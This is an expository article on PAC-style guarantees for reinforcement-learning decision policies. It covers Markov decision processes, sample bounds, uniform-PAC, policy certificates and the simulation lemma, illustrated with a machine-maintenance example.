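# Probably approximately correct guarantees for AI decision policies and what they certify

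## Decision policies, value and the idea of probably approximately correct

A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee is a mathematical statement that learning from random data will, with high probability, produce a result close to the best possible. A decision policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, and it is close to the best possible if its expected long-run reward is within a stated tolerance of the highest achievable. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced this form of guarantee in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) for programs that learn to recognise a concept from examples. Theorists of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, later extended it to decisions. Some researchers now propose it as a criterion for AI systems that would make decisions on behalf of a whole society.

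A guarantee of good average performance is often too weak. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a clinical trial, where researchers cannot assign a harmful treatment to thousands of patients while an algorithm converges. Similarly, nobody should use a treatment policy learned from old hospital records without some quantified confidence that it improves on current practice.

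### Markov decision processes

The standard model of repeated decisions under uncertainty is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities p (the chance of each possible next state, given the current state and action), a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

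In this example, a machine is good, worn or broken. Each day its owner either runs it, which earns 1, or services it, which earns nothing. The numbers are invented.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Run | 1 | Good (0.8) or worn (0.2) |
| Good | Service | 0 | Good |
| Worn | Run | 1 | Worn (0.8) or broken (0.2) |
| Worn | Service | 0 | Good |
| Broken | Either | 0 | Broken |

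A policy for this problem is a rule such as "always run" or "run when good, service when worn". It may also be random, in which case it gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a policy, from a given starting state, is the expected sum of all future rewards, with a reward that arrives t days from now multiplied by γᵗ:

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

There is no need to add up the infinite series by hand. The value of a state equals today's reward plus γ times the expected value of tomorrow's state (the Bellman equation), so a few linear equations are enough. With γ = 0.9, the careful policy of servicing a worn machine gives

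V(worn) = 0 + 0.9 × V(good)

V(good) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.8 × V(good) + 0.2 × V(worn)]

which solves to about 8.47 for a good machine and 7.63 for a worn one. For "always run" the same method gives 5.87 and 3.57. The careful policy is in fact optimal here: no other policy has a higher value from any state. "Always run" falls short of it by 2.6 from a good machine, so it would pass a tolerance of ε = 3 and fail a tolerance of ε = 1.

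Whether a shortfall of 2.6 is large depends on the range of possible values. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can have a value above 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in this example, so *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lets ε range only up to 1/(1 − γ). The same quantity is also the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which future rewards still matter. With γ = 0.9, about 35% of the total weight still falls on rewards ten or more steps away, so the horizon is not a sharp cut-off.

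The choice of γ can change which policy is optimal. At γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100 and, starting from a good machine, the careful policy is worth about 83.5 while "always run" is worth 9.4. At γ = 0.5 the ranking reverses, because future rewards count for so little that running the worn machine until it breaks is optimal. A policy is therefore "near-optimal" only relative to the reward and discount factor that somebody has chosen.

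### Learning from independent samples

So far the owner knows all the transition probabilities. In practice people have to estimate such probabilities from data, which is when a PAC guarantee becomes relevant. The idea is easiest to see in supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples and its output has no effect on the world.

Suppose a program must learn to tell worn machines from good ones by their sensor readings. It receives a random sample of correctly labelled machines and produces a rule. The rule will probably misjudge some unusual machines, because the sample contained few or none like them. It is also possible, though unlikely, that the whole sample was unrepresentative and the rule is bad throughout. The guarantee has a separate number for each problem. The tolerance ε is the largest fraction of future machines that the rule may misjudge, and the failure probability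 δ is the chance that the procedure produces a rule worse than that. This chance comes from the random draw of the training sample. Once the sample is drawn, the rule either meets the tolerance or does not, and δ describes how often the procedure would fail if it were repeated many times with fresh samples.

Valiant's own definition differs in some details. He used a single parameter h, with error and failure probability each at most 1/h, and remarked that two separate parameters would be more precise. His learned programs may miss true instances of the concept but must never accept false ones. He also required the running time to be at most polynomial in h and in the size of the problem, which made learnability a question about computation as well as statistics.

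The same paper illustrates the reasoning with an urn that holds a vast number of marbles of S types, in unknown proportions. The aim is to draw enough marbles to see types that together make up all but 1% of the urn. As long as the unseen types make up at least 1%, each draw has at least a 1% chance of turning up a new one, and this can happen at most S times. Valiant shows that 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough, where h is 100 for the 1% target. With ten types, about 2,920 draws meet the aim with a probability above 99%, whatever the proportions. The remaining 1% may still contain several unseen types.

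The guarantee holds whatever the shape of the distribution, but it assumes that the training examples are independent draws from the same distribution on which the rule will later be used. If the owner trains the program on machines from one factory and uses it in another, ε and δ no longer apply.

Hoeffding's inequality puts numbers on this for the simplest learning task, the estimation of an average. In the form that MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives, it bounds the chance that a sum of independent, bounded random variables strays far from its expected value. For the average of n samples that each lie between 0 and 1, it becomes

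P(|sample average − true mean| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). Estimating a mean to within 0.05 with 95% confidence means ε and δ are both 0.05, so n is ln(40)/0.005, or 738 samples. Halving the tolerance to 0.025 raises the number to 2,952. Cutting the failure probability tenfold instead, to 0.005, raises it only to 1,199. Increasing precision requires many more additional samples than increasing confidence in nearly all PAC results, since ε typically enters as 1/ε² and δ only through a logarithm.

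Learning usually means choosing among many candidate rules, which is harder than estimating the quality of one. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares it to picking an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. Among enough poor archers, one is likely to hit the bullseye by luck and be picked. The simplest protection is to require all the estimates to be accurate at once. With M candidates, this replaces δ with δ/M in the formula, so 1,000 candidates need 2,120 samples instead of 738. The candidate with the best measured score is then at most 2ε worse than the best one, because its score may be too high by up to ε and the best candidate's too low by up to ε.

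### When the learned rule acts

A policy violates the assumption behind all this. Steier names three difficulties absent from supervised learning: actions influence which data the learner sees, credit for an outcome must be divided among a sequence of decisions, and the distribution over states shifts whenever the policy changes.

The machine example shows each of them. Suppose the owner has always run every machine until it broke. The log then contains no servicing, so no matter how many days it covers, it provides no evidence that servicing restores a worn machine. Credit is also hard to assign, because running a worn machine earns 1 immediately while the loss, if it comes, falls on all later days. And an owner who switches to the careful policy will see a different mix of good and worn machines from the one in the log.

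Small errors can grow because of this shift in states. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) studies programs that learn to copy an expert, for instance in steering a car in a video game. Suppose such a program picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. If the states were independent draws, one would expect Tε mistakes over T steps. But a single mistake can take the program into situations that never occurred in the expert's demonstrations, where its error rate is unknown, and it may go on erring until the end. The expected number of mistakes can then grow to the order of T²ε. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 10 mistakes instead of 0.1. Ross and colleagues note that the quadratic bound is tight, meaning that the extra cost does grow quadratically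 in some problems. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) still lists this compounding of errors among the main challenges for learning from an expert's decisions.

A better bound holds if ε measures the error rate in the states that the learned policy visits. The extra cost is then at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant, but if recovery is impossible, u can be of the order of T, which makes the bound quadratic in T again. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger, aims for a low error rate of this kind by running the learned policy, recording what the expert would have done in each state it visits, and retraining on all the data collected so far.

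That remedy assumes that an imperfect policy can act safely while it is still learning, but some mistakes, such as breaking the machine in this example, cannot be undone. Even estimating how often a worn machine breaks when run can mean breaking many machines. To estimate that rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the owner would need 738 independent trials under Hoeffding's inequality. If the true rate is one in five, about 148 of those trials would end with a broken machine.

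### How far a model is from the world

Many methods avoid some of this experimentation by planning inside a world model, an estimate p̂ of the true transition probabilities p. A guarantee for the resulting policy must specify how accurate the model has to be, which requires a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. Two such measures are common.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. *Dynamics and Inference for Voter Model Processes* (2022) writes it in an equivalent form, as half the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes:

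TV(p, p̂) = ½ Σ |p(x) − p̂(x)|

The total variation distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. Suppose a worn machine breaks with probability 0.2 when run, and the model puts the probability at 0.1. The probabilities of breaking and surviving each differ by 0.1, and half the sum of these differences is 0.1, so the total variation distance is 0.1. With only two outcomes, the distance is always the difference between the true and modelled probabilities of either outcome. The measure is convenient for planning because it limits the error in any expected value. If a quantity lies between 0 and 1, its expectation under p̂ differs from its expectation under p by at most TV(p, p̂).

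The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly p̂ predicts outcomes that p generates:

KL(p‖p̂) = Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/p̂(x)]

A common way to score a probabilistic forecast is to penalize it by −ln of the probability it gave to what happened. The KL divergence is the average extra penalty that p̂ receives compared with a forecaster who knows p. For the worn machine it is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9), or about 0.044. Unlike total variation, it is not symmetric, and swapping p and p̂ gives 0.037.

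Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

TV(p, p̂) ≤ √(KL(p‖p̂)/2)

In the example, the right-hand side is √(0.044/2), or about 0.149, which is above the true distance of 0.1. Published versions can look different. Berend, Harremoës and Kontorovich (2012), in *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of $L_1$ balls*, write the inequality as KL ≥ V²/2, where V is the full sum of absolute differences. This is twice the distance used here, so the two statements agree. They also note that Pinsker's name is something of a misattribution, since Csiszár and Kullback obtained this explicit form in 1967.

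*KL Before and After Mixing* (2026) proves the inequality for two outcomes in two lines. With the model's probability q fixed, the divergence is a function of the true probability u. Its minimum is zero, at u = q, and its second derivative is 1/[u(1 − u)], which is at least 4 because u(1 − u) is at most ¼. Integrating twice from the minimum shows that the divergence is at least 2(u − q)², and rearranging gives the inequality. The case of many outcomes reduces to this one if we sort the outcomes into two groups, those to which p gives more probability than p̂ does and the rest, and treat each group as a single outcome. This grouping leaves the total variation distance unchanged and cannot increase the divergence.

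The inequality guarantees that a small KL divergence comes with a small total variation distance, but a small distance places no limit on the divergence. Berend and colleagues note that at every nonzero distance, some pairs of distributions have infinite divergence. Suppose that an accident happens once in a thousand runs under the true distribution p, and that the model p̂ gives it probability zero. The total variation distance is 0.001, but KL(p‖p̂) is infinite. With the arguments exchanged, the divergence would be only about 0.001. Requiring KL(p‖p̂) to be small is therefore stricter than it may look, since p̂ has to give some probability to everything that can happen.

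## How a near-optimality guarantee for a policy is stated

A classifier's guarantee needs only one formula because the classifier is used only after it has finished learning. A policy may cause losses while it is still learning. Some guarantees therefore bound how far the final policy falls short of optimal, while others bound the losses during learning.

### One policy at the end of training

The form closest to Valiant's lets the learner interact with the process for a while, after which it must output one policy π̂. Write V(π, s) for the value of policy π from state s, and V*(s) for the highest value that any policy achieves from s. The learner is (ε, δ)-PAC if

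P[V(π̂, s₀) ≥ V*(s₀) − ε] ≥ 1 − δ

for the starting state s₀. In words, training has a probability of at least 1 − δ of producing a policy that loses no more than ε against the best one. Steier states this for learning in episodes, which are runs of fixed length H after which the process starts again.

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved a guarantee for a learner that gets a single unbroken run, as in the many real processes that cannot be restarted. With discounted rewards, their algorithm halts in some state i and, with probability at least 1 − δ, outputs a policy whose value from i is at most ε below the optimal value V*(i). The guarantee applies only to state i. Discounting gives early rewards the most weight, so the learner can never make up for what Kearns and Singh call its "youthful mistakes", and they ask only for a good policy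 from the state where it halts.

In the machine example that may be very little. A learner that breaks the machine while exploring can halt in the broken state. Every policy is worth 0 there and is therefore optimal, so the learner's output satisfies the inequality even though the machine no longer works.

### The number of bad steps

Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner run on indefinitely and counted the steps on which it does badly. At step t the learner is in state s_t and follows some rule A_t, which includes whatever it will go on to learn. The step is a mistake if V(A_t, s_t) < V*(s_t) − ε. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, call a learner PAC-MDP (probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes) if, for every ε and δ,

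P[number of mistakes > B(S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ, 1/(1 − γ))] ≤ δ

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and B is a polynomial. The bound does not depend on the length of the run. If B comes to 50,000, the learner makes at most 50,000 mistakes whether it runs for a year or a thousand years, except with probability δ.

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, describe a simple algorithm that meets such a bound in an unknown process. It starts by assuming that every action in every state earns the largest possible reward. Once it has tried an action in a state often enough, it replaces that assumption with the reward and the frequencies of next states that it observed. It always follows the policy that is optimal under its current model. If this policy rarely leads to actions the algorithm has not tried often enough, the policy's value depends almost entirely on the tested part of the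 model, so the policy is near-optimal in the real process too. Otherwise, the algorithm has a good chance of soon trying one of those actions. This can happen only a limited number of times before every action has been tried often enough, which limits how long the algorithm is likely to perform poorly.

As Strehl and colleagues point out, the definition places no limit on when the mistakes happen or how bad they are. For example, with ε = 1, the value of the policy "always run" is 2.6 below optimal from a good machine and about 4.1 below from a worn one, so every day is a mistake until the machine breaks, which takes ten days on average. After that, no policy can do better, so no further day counts as a mistake. "Always run" is not PAC-MDP, because in other processes it would keep making mistakes forever, but in this one it makes very few. R-max would almost certainly break the machine too,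 since it has to run a worn machine many times before it drops its optimistic assumption.

Brafman and Tennenholtz defend this feature on the grounds that a learner without prior knowledge cannot tell that an action leads to a state of very low value until it has tried the action. It can therefore reasonably be expected to act near-optimally only in states that it can visit many times. They add that their results are mainly interesting for processes in which every state stays reachable from every other. The machine does not meet this condition, because nobody can repair it once it is broken.

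### Every tolerance at once

A learner that receives ε in advance need not get any closer to the optimum than ε. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) note in *Unifying PAC and Regret* that an (ε, δ)-PAC algorithm may stay more than ε/2 below the optimum in every episode, and that many algorithms stop learning once they have found an ε-optimal policy.

The usual alternative to a PAC guarantee is a bound on regret. If Δ_k is the policy's shortfall in episode k, the regret after T episodes is Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T. In a drug trial, a few severe complications can add up to the same regret as many minor side effects. Regret bounds also grow with T, so an algorithm can satisfy such a bound and still make infinitely many large mistakes, provided they become rare enough.

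Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill's own criterion, uniform-PAC, covers all tolerances together. Let N_ε be the number of episodes in which the shortfall exceeds ε. An ordinary PAC bound limits N_ε for one chosen ε. An algorithm is uniform-PAC if

P[there is an ε > 0 with N_ε > F(S, A, H, 1/ε, log(1/δ))] ≤ δ

where F is again a polynomial. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, the number of episodes worse than 1 below optimal, the number worse than 0.1 and the number worse than 0.001 all stay within their limits. If F grows no faster than 1/ε² (up to logarithms), it also follows that the shortfall tends to zero with the same probability.

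A bound on regret follows in a few lines. A shortfall of 0.3 exceeds every tolerance from 0 up to 0.3, so the sum of all shortfalls equals the number of episodes that exceed ε, integrated over ε. At most T episodes can exceed any tolerance, which gives

R(T) ≤ ∫₀ᴴ min(T, N_ε) dε

and if N_ε is at most C/ε², the integral is below 2√(CT). Let C be 100 and let there be a million episodes of ten steps, with at most 1 to earn per step. The regret is then below 20,000, an average shortfall of 0.02 per episode. A PAC bound for ε = 0.1 alone would allow 10,000 episodes to lose everything and all the others to lose 0.1 each, or 199,000 in total. Beyond that point the PAC total keeps growing in proportion to T, while the uniform-PAC total grows only with its square root.

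Existing algorithms did not meet the criterion because of their confidence intervals. Some intervals held for only a finite number of episodes and would eventually fail. Others widened with the total number of episodes, which made the algorithm retry every action forever. Dann and colleagues replaced them with intervals that hold at all times simultaneously.

"Unifying PAC and Regret" also proves that no algorithm can guarantee both a finite number of mistakes for small ε and an expected regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, even when the only choice is between two slot machines. A finite mistake bound requires the learner to eventually stop playing the machine that looks worse. There is some chance that this machine is actually the better one, and then the learner loses a little in every later round. Uniform-PAC is consistent with this result because its regret bound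 holds only with probability 1 − δ. In the remaining runs, regret may grow in proportion to T.

### A bound before each episode

None of these guarantees gives a doctor a figure for the next patient. Δ_k is hidden during learning, since the learner sees only the reward it happened to get and not the best it could have expected. Dann, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Certificates*, therefore require the algorithm to report two things before each episode k: an interval I_k for the expected reward of its current policy π_k, and a number ε_k that its shortfall should not exceed. All the reports have to be correct together:

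P[for every k: Δ_k ≤ ε_k and V(π_k) ∈ I_k] ≥ 1 − δ

This condition alone is trivial to satisfy, because an algorithm could always report the largest possible shortfall. The definition therefore also bounds either the sum of the reports over T episodes or the number of reports above any threshold ε. The bound on the number of reports is stronger and implies uniform-PAC, while the bound on the sum implies a regret bound.

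Optimistic algorithms, such as R-max, can produce the certificates with little extra computation. They already maintain an upper bound on the optimal value, calculated from the most favourable model consistent with the data. The least favourable consistent model gives a lower bound on the value of the current policy. As long as the true process is among the consistent models, the policy's value falls short of the optimum by at most the difference between the two bounds.

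In medicine, each patient can be an episode, with the patient's background as additional input. The certificate might then be 0.3 for a common type of patient and 4 for a rare one, and a doctor could take over the second case. Steier similarly recommends deploying the policy only once its certificate has fallen below the desired tolerance. Certificates concern expected reward, so a patient may still fare badly under a policy with no shortfall. Dann and colleagues leave certificates for the variability of outcomes to future work.

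### Same ε and δ, different guarantees

The symbols ε and δ leave several things open, which the theorems settle in different ways.

| Guarantee | δ is a probability over | Where the bound holds | Best among |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Singh, discounted reward | The learner's run | The state in which it halts | All policies |
| Kearns and Singh, average reward | The learner's run | The run as a whole | Policies that settle within T steps |
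| PAC-MDP | The learner's run | States it visits, apart from the mistakes | All policies |
| Uniform-PAC | All training episodes | On average over starting states | All policies |
| Policy certificates | All training episodes | The start of the coming episode | All policies |

Suppose the owner of 1,000 machines has two offers for maintenance software, and both suppliers state that their policy is within 0.5 of the best with a probability of at least 99%. Supplier A trains one policy on a log of past operation and installs it on every machine. Supplier B has an accurate simulator and installs a separate program on each machine. Each program draws its own simulated runs and computes its own policy from them.

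If each failure probability is exactly 1%, the expected number of machines with a bad policy is ten under both offers. With A, however, there is a 99% chance that no machine has a bad policy and a 1% chance that all of them do. With B, some machines almost certainly have one, since the chance that all 1,000 programs succeed is about 1 in 23,000. Supplier A's δ is a probability over the training data, and supplier B's is over the planner's own sampling. Unlike B's planner, the one in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm* draws new samples around the current state at each decision to find a near-optimal action there.

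The two offers may also differ in the states they cover. Suppose A's bound holds from every state, B's is an average over the fleet, and one machine in twenty is an older model. If all machines start in good condition, a policy that is optimal for the newer machines but runs every older one until it breaks loses 2.6 on each older machine but only 0.13 on average, so it meets B's bound but not A's. In general, a bound of ε on the average shortfall allows a shortfall of up to ε/q in a group that makes up a fraction q of the starting states, so anyone in a small group should ask for a bound on that group.

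A bound "for every state" is ambiguous. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's definition of a probably approximately aligned policy, in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024), requires the inequality to hold with probability at least 1 − δ for any given state. This is weaker than requiring it to hold in all states at once with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 states and δ = 0.01, as many as ten states may fail on average, and at least one may fail every time, though not always the same one.

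A guarantee can also be weak when the learner is compared only with the best policy in a limited class. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) studies learners that must come within ε of the best policy in a given class, such as the policies a certain neural network can represent, without assuming that the class contains an optimal policy. If the fleet has no wear sensors, B's program might have only two policies to choose from, always running a machine or always servicing it. Always servicing earns nothing from a good machine, so "always run" is the best in this class. The program could choose it and meet its guarantee with a shortfall of zero, but every machine that starts out good would still lose 2.6 compared with careful maintenance. Kearns and Singh's average-reward theorem is also restricted, to policies that settle quickly, but that restriction is easier to justify. If the best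 policy needs a million steps to reach a distant source of reward, no learner can match its average in a thousand.

As with a classifier, each supplier's 99% describes the procedure, not the policy the owner gets. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning*, observe that separate runs of a PAC learner can return different near-optimal policies, potentially exponentially many. With three states, two actions and ten steps, there are about a billion ways to assign an action to each state at each step. Zhang and colleagues convert any such learner into one whose output lies, with high probability, on a list whose length is of order S²AH², which is 1,800 here up to a constant factor. Nobody can write the list down in advance, because it depends on the unknown process.

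Policy certificates give more information about the particular policy a learner produces, because the learner will report a large ε_k when its data are uninformative. The confidence level 1 − δ still applies to the procedure that computes the certificates. An owner who wants evidence about one fixed policy can test it on fresh cases, and δ is then a probability over the draw of those cases.

### How failures accumulate

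When δ applies once to a whole training run, the chance of failure stays the same however long the policy is in use, but when δ applies to each decision, the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of decisions. Suppose a planner draws fresh samples for every decision and fails with probability 1 in 10,000 each time, independently of the others. The chance that it makes 10,000 decisions without a failure is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

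If each of 10,000 decisions has a 0.01% chance of failing, the expected number of failures is one, whether or not the failures are independent. Without independence, the chance of at least one failure could be anywhere from 0.01%, if the failures always coincide, to 100%, if exactly one decision in every 10,000 fails. Limiting each decision's chance of failure to 0.05 divided by the number of decisions, or 5 in a million, ensures at least a 95% chance of no failures, even without independence. With independence, the limit could be 5.13 in a million, so the general rule is only slightly stricter.

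A much smaller failure probability also requires only moderately more samples. An estimate to within 0.05 takes 738 samples at δ = 0.05 and 2,580 at δ = 5 in a million. A system with no planned end needs a failure probability per decision that shrinks over time, because with any fixed one, independent failures will eventually occur. Giving decision number t a failure probability of δ/(t(t + 1)) works, since these terms add up to δ over infinitely many decisions. With δ = 0.05, the ten-thousandth decision would then need 4,422 samples for each estimate.

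A small δ also says nothing about how bad a failure is. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the guarantee limits the expected shortfall only to

(1 − δ)ε + δ/(1 − γ)

because a failed policy may lose everything. For ε = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9 this comes to about 0.6, most of it due to the tolerance. At γ = 0.999 it is about 10.5, of which 10 comes from the 1% of failures. For policies with long horizons, then, δ may matter more than ε.

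Fresh samples make the sampling errors independent, but all the samples come from the same simulator. If the simulator's breakdown rate for worn machines is too low, the error affects every decision in the same direction, and no choice of δ for the sampling accounts for it.

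## How errors in a world model become losses for the policy

An error in the simulator can cause a larger loss when a plan looks further ahead. Kearns and Singh proved the basic result, the simulation lemma, as a step toward their PAC guarantee. The lemma compares a policy's value in the real process, with transition probabilities p, to its value in a model with transition probabilities p̂. In the version below, all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's rewards are exact. The only error is in the transition probabilities, and it is measured by η, the largest total variation distance between p and p̂ over all state-action pairs.

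### The simulation lemma

Let V(s) be the policy's value from state s in the real process and V̂(s) its value in the model. Today's reward is the same in both, so it cancels from the two Bellman equations:

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ[Σ p(s′)V(s′) − Σ p̂(s′)V̂(s′)]

Here p(s′) and p̂(s′) are the chances that the policy's action in s leads to s′. Adding and subtracting Σ p̂(s′)V(s′) inside the bracket splits the gap into two parts:

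V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [p(s′) − p̂(s′)]V(s′) + γ Σ p̂(s′)[V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The first sum contains only the error about the next step. Since V lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and total variation distance limits the error in any expected value, this sum is at most η/(1 − γ). The second sum is an average of the gaps from tomorrow onwards, so it cannot exceed D, the largest gap from any state. Together these give D ≤ γη/(1 − γ) + γD, and solving for D gives the lemma:

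D ≤ γη/(1 − γ)²

The effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) appears twice in the bound on the policy's loss because a single wrong step can lose all the reward that would have followed it, and there are about 1/(1 − γ) steps at which this can happen. The quadratic growth in loss that Ross and colleagues found for imitated policies has the same cause.

In the earlier example, the model gives a worn machine a breakdown rate of 0.1 instead of 0.2. With γ = 0.9, the lemma allows a gap of 9 between a policy's value in the model and its true value, almost the whole range of 10. Starting from a worn machine, "always run" is worth 5.26 in the model and 3.57 in reality, so the actual gap is 1.69. The careful policy has no gap because it never runs a worn machine, so the error doesn't affect it.

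### A tight bound

At γ = 0.99 and η = 0.005, the classical bound is 49.5, out of a maximum value of 100. At η = 0.02 it is 198, which exceeds the maximum and so gives no restriction. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the slack to the recursive step, which allows a new error of η every day, even for runs that have already gone wrong. At η = 0.005, adding errors this way would give a total variation distance of up to 1.5 between the real and modelled state distributions after 300 days, although total variation distance cannot exceed 1.

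The bound instead comes from the overlap of the two distributions, which is the sum, over all states, of the smaller of the two probabilities, and equals 1 minus the total variation distance. The overlap starts at 1 and each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − η of it, so at least (1 − η)ᵗ remains after t steps. After 300 days, at least 22% remains, so the distance is at most 0.78.

One can picture a real run and a simulated run that stay together with probability at least 1 − η at each step. While they are together they earn the same rewards. Once they part, the worst case is that one earns 1 every day and the other earns nothing. The gap in value is therefore at most

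Σ γᵗ[1 − (1 − η)ᵗ] = γη/((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γη))

where the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. (Lobel and Parr's own formula looks different because their error ε_T is the full sum of absolute differences, which equals 2η.) At γ = 0.99 and η = 0.005 the bound is about 33.1.

A two-state example shows that this bound is tight. In the real process, the first state gives a reward of 1, the second gives 0, and neither ever leads to the other. The model is the same except that the first state leads to the second with probability η. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.005, the first state's value is 100 in the real process and 1/(1 − γ(1 − η)), or 66.9, in the model, so the gap is 33.1. The error has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.985. The example also works if the real process and the model are swapped, in which case the model omits a real breakdown that has a one in 200 chance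 of happening each day.

The table gives both bounds for η = 0.005.

| γ | Classical bound | Tight bound | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | 33.1 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 4,995 | 833 | 1,000 |

The improvement is large only where both bounds are too weak to be very useful. Lobel and Parr show that the classical bound is the best linear approximation to theirs for small errors. To keep the gap below 1 at γ = 0.99, η must be at most 0.000101 under the classical bound and 0.000102 under the tight one. A small tolerance over a long horizon still requires a very accurate model.

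### Policies optimised in the model

The lemma concerns a policy that somebody fixed in advance. A planner does something else: it searches the model for the policy with the highest value there. Call this policy π̂, and call the policy that is best in reality π*. The real loss from using π̂ splits into three parts:

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The middle bracket is never positive, since π̂ is the best policy in the model. The other two brackets each compare one policy in two processes, so the simulation lemma bounds each of them, and the total is at most twice the lemma's bound. At γ = 0.99 and η = 0.005, this maximum is 66.2 with the tight bound and 99 with the classical one.

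In the machine example, the careful policy is still optimal in the model when the modelled breakdown rate is 0.1, so the planner loses nothing. "Always run" becomes optimal in the model only if that rate falls below about 0.035. Suppose the modelled rate is 0.03. Starting from a worn machine, "always run" is then worth 7.87 in the model and the careful policy 7.63, so the planner chooses "always run", whose real value is 3.57. The three brackets are 0, −0.24 and 4.30, which add up to a loss of 4.06. The loss comes from the model's overestimate of the chosen policy. A planner that picks the policy with the highest modelled value tends to pick one that the model overestimates, as in the example of the archers who each shot once.

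The factor of 2 also allows for the model underestimating the best policy, which can happen while it overestimates the chosen one. Suppose a buyer chooses between two machines that each earn 1 a day until they fail. The first never fails and the second fails with probability 0.01 a day, but the model gives both a probability of 0.005. At γ = 0.99, the machines are worth 100 and 50.3, but the model values both at 66.9. A buyer who relies on the model could therefore pick the second machine and lose almost 50, well above the bound of 33.1 on the gap between a single policy's true value and its value in the model.

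At this discount factor, η has to be about 0.00005 or less to keep the loss of an optimised policy below 1. Pinsker's inequality converts this kind of requirement into a bound on the KL divergence, which is how Berdoz and Wattenhofer's theorem states its accuracy condition.

### Average errors

An obvious difficulty with η is that it is a maximum over all states and actions, including those that the data never reached. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this maximum is hard to achieve or even to assess, whereas the usual training procedure minimises the average error on the data. They give a second version of the lemma for that case. Let κ be the model's average KL divergence from the real process over the states and actions in the data. Let κ_π be the largest KL divergence, in any state, between the action probabilities of the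 policy under evaluation and those of the policy that collected the data. For rewards up to 1, the gap in value is at most

√2 γ√κ/(1 − γ)² + 2√2 √κ_π/(1 − γ)²

The horizon is still squared, and the second term does not shrink however well the model fits the data. That term can be large even when the new policy differs little from the old one. Suppose the log comes from an owner who serviced worn machines half the time, at random, and the new policy would service them 52.5% of the time. Then κ_π is 0.00125, and at γ = 0.9 the second term is 10, the largest value any policy can have. If the new policy takes an action the owner never took, κ_π is infinite. The bound is loose, but departing from the logged behaviour is a real problem, as in the earlier example where the log contained no servicing. How well the data cover the new policy's behaviour also determines how much data a guarantee requires.

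Luo and colleagues mention the practical response of simulating only short stretches, often fewer than ten steps, starting from states in the data. Another response is to train the model until a second program can no longer tell its simulated transitions from real ones, with the states themselves drawn from simulated runs, rather than fitting each transition separately. The first term of the bound then grows only in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). Luo and colleagues conclude that this solves the problem of compounding error. That seems too generous, because the bound now uses a different measure of error, which includes the drift of the simulated runs. They note that reducing this error to the same value takes more samples. The term for the distance between policies also still grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)².

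Total variation distance also ignores how much two states differ. If a machine will be at 70.0 degrees and the model predicts 70.1 with certainty, the distance is 1, as large as if the model had predicted a fire. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so a near miss counts as a small error. Luo and colleagues reproduce a bound that Kavosh Asadi and colleagues proved for this distance in 2018, for a process with only one action. It depends on a number K, which says by how much a step can magnify the difference between two states. The gap is at most

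γcw/((1 − γ)(1 − γK))

where w is the largest one-step error and c says how steeply the reward changes between neighbouring states. At γ = 0.99, the factor in front of cw is 196 if each step halves differences (K = 0.5) and 9,900 if differences persist (K = 1). Long horizons are thus much less of a problem in a process that tends to return to the same course after a disturbance. A machine that breaks for good is the opposite case.

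### Models that are accurate about value

A more direct measure of the model's error appears in the derivation of the lemma. It is the sum Σ [p(s′) − p̂(s′)]V(s′) at each step, which reaches η/(1 − γ) only if the model shifts probability between the best and worst possible states. Suppose worn machines break at a rate of 0.2 because the motor burns out, but the model predicts gearbox failures at that rate instead. The total variation distance is 0.2, and the classical bound at γ = 0.9 is 18. Yet the model gives the exact value of every policy, because a broken machine is worth nothing whichever part failed.

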